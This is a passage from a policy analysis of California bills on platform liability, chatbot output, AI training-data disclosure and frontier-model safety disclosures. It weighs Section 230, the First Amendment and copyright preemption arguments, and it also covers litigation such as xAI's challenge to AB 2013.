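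Staff were in effect recommending a bill that someone would challenge in court, as a way to change how courts read Section 230. The Assembly Appropriations Committee also expected litigation over the limits of the federal law. It estimated that defending the bill would cost the state Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the department hired legal staff.

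Their best authority was *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let her mother's lawsuit go forward. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

The court took that reasoning from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's ruling on Florida and Texas laws about content moderation. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges users' posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to what users do online, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts. In June 2026, a Florida judge refused to decide that state's case without a trial, as Masnick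 reported on the technology site Techdirt.

*Anderson* does not bind courts in California. The Ninth Circuit has held that Section 230 protects algorithms that recommend content if they treat all content alike. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117 (Bauer-Kahan and Dixon)* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit has not adopted *Anderson*, although two of its judges urged a change in 2026.

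Staff also overstated the Ninth Circuit's main exception to Section 230. A platform loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, as a housing site did when it made users answer discriminatory questions. Staff's version covers platforms that contribute to unlawful *conduct*, which is much broader. Showing a threat to more people may increase the harm, but it isn't what makes the post unlawful, because the post was already a threat when the user wrote it.

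### The dilemma between Section 230 and free speech

To avoid Section 230, the theory behind SB 771 treats a recommendation as the platform's own act. If that act is expression, as the court held in *Anderson*, the platform can claim First Amendment protection. The state could reply that an algorithm sorts posts mechanically and expresses nothing, but that would make the platform look like a neutral conduit for users' speech, and Ninth Circuit precedent gives neutral conduits Section 230 protection.

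FIRE thinks the state loses under both the First Amendment and Section 230. It argued in its veto request that the two protections are separate and that both can cover a platform's choice of what to publish. Congress protected platforms as publishers, and publishing is a classic First Amendment activity. If having a right to curate posts made every post the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect almost nothing. This is a serious objection to *Anderson*, and it explains why the decision would change so much if other courts followed it.

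The state can still defend liability in extreme cases, because the First Amendment doesn't protect true threats, whoever makes them. Judiciary staff therefore argued that SB 771 was no more likely to violate the First Amendment than the civil rights laws themselves. That argument holds if the platform itself meets every requirement for liability under those laws, including the required state of mind. It is weak when an algorithm promotes a post because people click on it, since it's possible that nobody at the company has seen the post.

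Much of the dispute is therefore about what platforms know. The friend in the sponsors' story knows what the flyers say. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a First Amendment scholar, instead compared platforms to a bookstore when she spoke to Katzenberger of Politico. A bookstore, she said, isn't liable for putting a controversial book in its front window. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state can't punish a bookseller who doesn't know what is in a book, because booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected. FIRE argued that SB 771 would have the same effect online. A platform deemed to know how its algorithm works could be called reckless for using it at all.

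Supporters of SB 771 denied that it lowered any standard. The Assembly floor analysis, which Privacy committee staff wrote, said that aiding and abetting still required knowledge of the wrongdoer's purpose and an intent to help. Under that standard, the bill would rarely have applied to an ordinary recommendation system. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that platforms had aided a terrorist attack when their algorithms showed users ISIS content. FIRE inferred that SB 771 must create a new form of liability for recklessness, because otherwise it would accomplish almost nothing. The text doesn't compel that reading, because the lower penalty could apply after a court has found a violation under existing law, but the ambiguity would have been expensive for platforms under either reading.

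TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber argued that, faced with such large penalties, platforms would remove lawful posts based on unproven complaints and might drop features such as direct messages. They also cited *Taamneh* as a decision about Section 230, but Judiciary staff correctly pointed out that the Court did not discuss Section 230 in that opinion.

Many groups outside the industry also opposed the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 771* (2025) lists dozens of Arab American, Muslim, Palestinian rights and left-wing groups against it, while many Jewish organizations supported it.

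The Assembly's amendments removed violations of the Penal Code from the bill, revised its findings and delayed it until January 2027. They left both algorithm clauses in place, so they didn't resolve the main legal dispute. The Assembly passed the bill 51 to 2, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025, so the strong case for challenging it was never tested in court. He called the bill "premature" and wanted to find out first whether existing civil rights laws covered violations committed through algorithms.

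Plaintiffs have since made progress with a different theory, in which the harm comes from a product's design rather than any particular post. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating a consumer protection law. A Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages to a woman who blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for worsening her mental health. Both courts rejected the companies' Section 230 defenses. SB 771 fits this theory poorly, because a civil rights claim about a threat depends on the threat's content.

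The Ninth Circuit has not yet settled how far the design theory goes. In August 2026, it held that Meta could not appeal a Section 230 ruling before the trial court had finished the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision. Much of Section 230's practical value is that it can end a case early, and EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warned that small services would also face long and costly lawsuits.

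### Who answers for text an AI system writes

Section 230 probably doesn't cover most text that a chatbot composes, because a company whose model writes a new sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it. At the Supreme Court's 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so fall outside the protection, though his remark isn't a ruling.

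Companies can claim immunity under Section 230 by arguing that a model only recombines what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt produced the answer. This defense is most persuasive when the system repeats an identifiable source. A chatbot that quotes a diner's false restaurant review word for word resembles a search engine. If the chatbot invents a case of food poisoning, the restaurant has no diner to sue, and the company has a much weaker claim to immunity. Summaries fall in between, because a model can introduce a false statement while condensing accurate reviews.

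AB 316, which became law in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, for example, the company can't escape liability by saying that the model came up with the advice on its own. The company can still dispute that the advice caused the injury, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company that altered the model. It also keeps any Section 230 or First Amendment defense, and the plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary legal claim.

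HR 117, a 2026 Assembly resolution by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Diane Dixon, urges Congress to pass a bipartisan bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The deadline is meant to push companies to negotiate a replacement. The resolution objects that technology companies have begun to claim Section 230 immunity in court for their chatbots' output. The Assembly adopted it on August 6, according to GovBuddy's *House Resolution No. 117* (2026). No organization had registered opposition when the Privacy committee heard it. The resolution has no legal force. Repeal would remove the defense that defeated AB 2655, but platforms could still raise the First Amendment objections that Judge Mendez did not rule on.

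## Training-data disclosure and duties on model developers

Section 230 gives little protection to a company whose model generates its own text, but developers can invoke other federal law against state rules. AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained a generative AI model on their work. The dispute over the bill was mainly about copyright law and feasibility. Opponents hardly mentioned free speech, although AB 2013, a training-data law, now faces a First Amendment challenge.

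### What AB 412 required

The bill covered works that the owner had registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office, along with certain sound recordings made before 1972. Under the version the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed in May 2025, a developer had to record the covered works it knew it had used, make reasonable efforts to identify others, and record who owned them. It also had to let owners submit requests through its website.

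The committee's analysis, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 412*, describes two ways the owner of a work could find out whether a developer had used it. If the developer already had a record of using the work, it would have to tell the owner. Otherwise, the owner could send an "approximate content fingerprint", a code computed from a file, and the developer would check whether it matched anything in its training data. Similar files have similar fingerprints, so the check can find cropped or resized copies, but nobody can rebuild the original file from its fingerprint.

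Suppose a photographer has registered twelve pictures, and the developer receives her request on March 1. Its records show that it used three of them. She supplies fingerprints for the other nine, and five match files in the dataset. By March 31, the developer must tell her about the three pictures it knows it used and the five that are probably in its data. It doesn't have to pay her, remove the pictures or say where it got them. If it has sent nothing by the end of April 10, it has committed ten daily violations, and she can sue for $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater.

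### Why artists wanted the list

An artist who doesn't know whether a company copied her work will struggle to sue or negotiate a license. In the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), Travis Manfredi, a witness for the bill, said courts dismiss claims when owners can't show at the outset that the training data included their work. The owners then never reach discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

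The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains why infringement is hardest to prove for little-known artists. Similarity alone isn't enough, so a copyright owner also needs evidence of copying, which can include evidence that the developer had access to the work. A famous artist can point to how widely the work circulated, but an obscure one may have to file an expensive lawsuit just to learn whether the developer ever had the work.

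EFF disagreed in *A.B. 412* (2026), a letter to a Senate committee. It argued that uncertainty about training data had not kept copyright owners out of court, and cited more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Those lawsuits are good evidence that media companies and organized groups of authors can sue, but weaker evidence that an illustrator who can't afford a lawyer can.

AB 412's list would have told an author that her book was in the data, but not whether the developer had bought or pirated it. That difference mattered in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), where a federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use, meaning that it was lawful without permission, but refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies. The company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

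### Whether developers could comply

CalChamber (2025), writing for a coalition of nine business and technology groups, called the bill "manifestly impossible". Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or records an original work, so it covers most of what people post online. No database reliably links all this material to its owners, and a single web page can contain text, photographs and advertisements that belong to different people.

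Much of this argument was out of date. Bauer-Kahan had limited the bill to registered works in March 2025, before either Assembly committee heard it. In one passage of its July letter, the coalition also complained about a seven-day deadline that the Judiciary Committee's amendments had already extended to 30 days.

EFF pointed out that even registered works can be hard to document, because one registration can cover a group of photographs with little information about each, and an owner may register a work after the developer has searched for it. These are strong objections to making developers document works in advance, but they are much weaker against the request process, because the owner supplies the registration number and the developer doesn't need to find the owner.

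The two sides also disagreed about fingerprints. CalChamber said developers clean their data and break it into small units before training, so a fingerprint of the original file might not match. A file in a dataset may also never be used for training. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Zhao replied that a developer could compute fingerprints in a single pass through the data, using little computation. His reply is persuasive for new models, because their developers can fingerprint files before processing them. For older models, the argument holds only if the developer kept the files.

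Small developers had a better complaint, because the bill had no size threshold and applied to anyone who substantially modified a model. A startup that adapted another developer's model could have been held responsible for training data it had never seen. The Judiciary Committee's amendments were meant to make developers responsible only for their own training. EFF still warned in 2026 that large companies could afford to attempt compliance while independent programmers could not.

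### Does federal copyright law preempt the bill?

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts some state laws. Courts apply it only when a state law both concerns works that copyright covers and creates rights "equivalent" to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy, distribute, perform and display the work.

The coalition said the Act exclusively governs the "subject matter and activities" that copyright law regulates. EFF described the section in similar terms. Both descriptions are too broad because they leave out the requirement that the rights be equivalent.

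Assembly Judiciary staff thought AB 412 would probably meet the first part of the test, since it applied to registered copyrights. They called the second part "more complex". Under a California appeals court decision, *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), a state claim survives if it has an extra element that makes it qualitatively different from an infringement claim. Staff noted that AB 412 didn't restrict the use of any work and required only records and disclosure. They reported supporters' view that this was a "transparency right", but didn't predict how a court would rule.

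The supporters' argument is strong because AB 412 and copyright law punish different conduct. A developer could infringe a copyright and still comply with AB 412 by admitting that it had used the work, or train lawfully and still violate AB 412 by ignoring the owner's letter. Senate Judiciary staff reached the same conclusion in 2026, but they relied partly on the bill's request procedure and deadlines. Those details matter less, because a state could add a form and a deadline to an ordinary copying claim without changing what the claim was about.

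State law can also be preempted if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. Assembly Judiciary staff did not discuss this kind of preemption. Opponents later argued that Congress had already decided when copyright owners could get information before suing, because the Copyright Act lets them obtain subpoenas in some situations. Senate staff said they could not predict the result because the Ninth Circuit had no clear test for such conflicts under the Act.

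This is a more serious threat to the bill than Section 301. Only copyright owners could use AB 412, and many would do so to prepare for infringement suits. But a limited federal subpoena power doesn't show that Congress wanted to prohibit every other form of disclosure. Members of Congress have proposed similar duties, including a 2024 bill that would have let copyright owners subpoena AI developers for training records. That proposal suggests that existing federal law didn't provide such a tool, but it doesn't settle whether states may create one.

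CalChamber raised another possible conflict, which is that a company might have to keep a detailed repository of works to answer requests. Under *Bartz*, keeping a library of copies can infringe copyright even when training on them is lawful, and a state law that forced companies to infringe would plainly conflict with the Act. But AB 412 required only records, and developers could have kept fingerprints of the works instead of copies.

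### What the committee changed and how the bill ended

The committee passed AB 412 as amended by 9 votes to 1 on May 6, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. At the hearing, Chris Micheli of the Civil Justice Association of California agreed with staff on the first part of the preemption test and argued that the bill met the second part too. The members who spoke were more concerned about a new exemption for noncommercial research. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur cited Napster, the file-sharing service, as a warning about projects that start out noncommercial.

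The analysis labels the changes "Author's Amendments", but Bauer-Kahan told members that the research exemption came from the committee. Legislators had narrowed the exemption by June 2026.

| Provision | Before the May 2025 hearing | As the committee passed it | Text of June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to document covered works | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to answer | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
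| Limit on requests | None | One per quarter for each model, unless there is new information | Same |
| Search method | Fingerprints | Fingerprints, with outside tools allowed | Any suitable method that can find altered copies |
| Research exemption | None | Noncommercial academic or government research | Such research only if universities or government entities alone develop and use the model |
| Chance to fix a violation | None | None | 30 days after notice of a lawsuit |

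Staff said the amendments reduced the risk of unfair liability, and the longer deadline and limit on requests support that claim. They also noted that courts could award actual damages instead of the fixed amount, but that would not help developers, because the bill gave owners whichever sum was greater.

The 2026 changes addressed more of the opponents' objections. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes amendments that removed the documentation duty and left only the request process. Senate Judiciary then added a chance to fix violations, so the developer in the photographer's case could avoid a lawsuit by sending the list within 30 days of her warning. But the final text covered only datasets and records that the developer still maintained, so a company that had deleted its data might have had little to search.

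The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on June 23. On August 3, the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, which is used for bills that may cost the state money. The committee held it there on August 13, and it died when the two-year session ended that month. The outcome doesn't show that senators accepted the preemption argument.

### Why opponents did not argue compelled speech

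The coalition's letters of March and July 2025 and EFF's 2026 letter raise preemption but not the First Amendment. Judiciary staff did not discuss free speech either. These omissions are surprising at first, since AB 412 would have forced companies to disclose information they wanted to keep secret.

Even preemption was a secondary argument. It takes up one short paragraph near the end of the coalition's March letter, CCIA's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan) Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the July letter repeats that paragraph. Both letters are mostly about cost, trade secrets and feasibility.

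The opponents did not explain their choice, but three reasons are likely. Preemption could have defeated the whole bill regardless of which speech test applied. The disclosure was also a factual answer to one person, which would help the state under the lenient Zauderer standard. And the coalition had praised AB 2013 for balancing transparency and confidentiality, so it would have been awkward to argue that California could not require any disclosures about training data.

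### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A photographer can't learn from the summary whether her own pictures were used. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It has no enforcement provision of its own, but the Assembly Privacy Committee thought the state's Unfair Competition Law could be used to enforce it.

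The Privacy Committee passed AB 2013 by 8 votes to 1. Judiciary staff described the law in their analysis of AB 412, but they did not mention having reviewed it before or consider whether it was constitutional.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, summarizes its main claims: that the law forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and makes it give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

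On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The ruling is a useful early win for the state, but it does not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the level of scrutiny is in dispute, according to Lawfare. The state can argue that a summary of training data is factual information about a product, unlike the reports on controversial speech in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief urging the court to uphold Bernal's decision on the First Amendment claim. Supporting briefs were due on July 22, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision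 later in the year.

### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and SB 1047

A ruling on AB 2013 could also affect SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The version that the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed on July 1, 2025, protected employees who reported serious risks and included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it did not require developers to publish safety documents.

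Wiener added the main publication duties on July 8. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, release a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only later committees examined these provisions, so the Judiciary Committee's vote is no evidence that its staff thought the duties would survive a First Amendment challenge.

The enacted law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A description of the tests a company runs is factual, which favors the lenient Zauderer standard. A judgment about whether a model could cause a catastrophe is easier to dispute, so a company could compare it to the reports in *X Corp.*

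SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, came before the committee in July 2024. It relied much more than SB 53 on directly controlling developers' conduct. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which makes it less intrusive but more exposed to a compelled speech claim.

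### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In late 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including those that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, a description that could fit AB 2013 and SB 53.

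The order can't preempt either law by itself, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make one. The order called for a proposed federal statute but specified that the proposal should not preempt state child safety laws. If Congress followed that plan, California's chatbot rules for children would be safer from preemption than its disclosure laws.

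Assembly Judiciary staff considered a narrower federal threat in their 2025 analysis of AB 412. They mentioned unconfirmed rumors that Trump might declare all AI training on copyrighted works to be fair use, and they expected immediate legal challenges if he did. Their constitutional comment on SB 1119, the children's chatbot bill, came six months after the December order but dealt only with compelled speech. Senate Judiciary staff discussed preemption at length in their June 2026 analysis of AB 412, but only under the Copyright Act.
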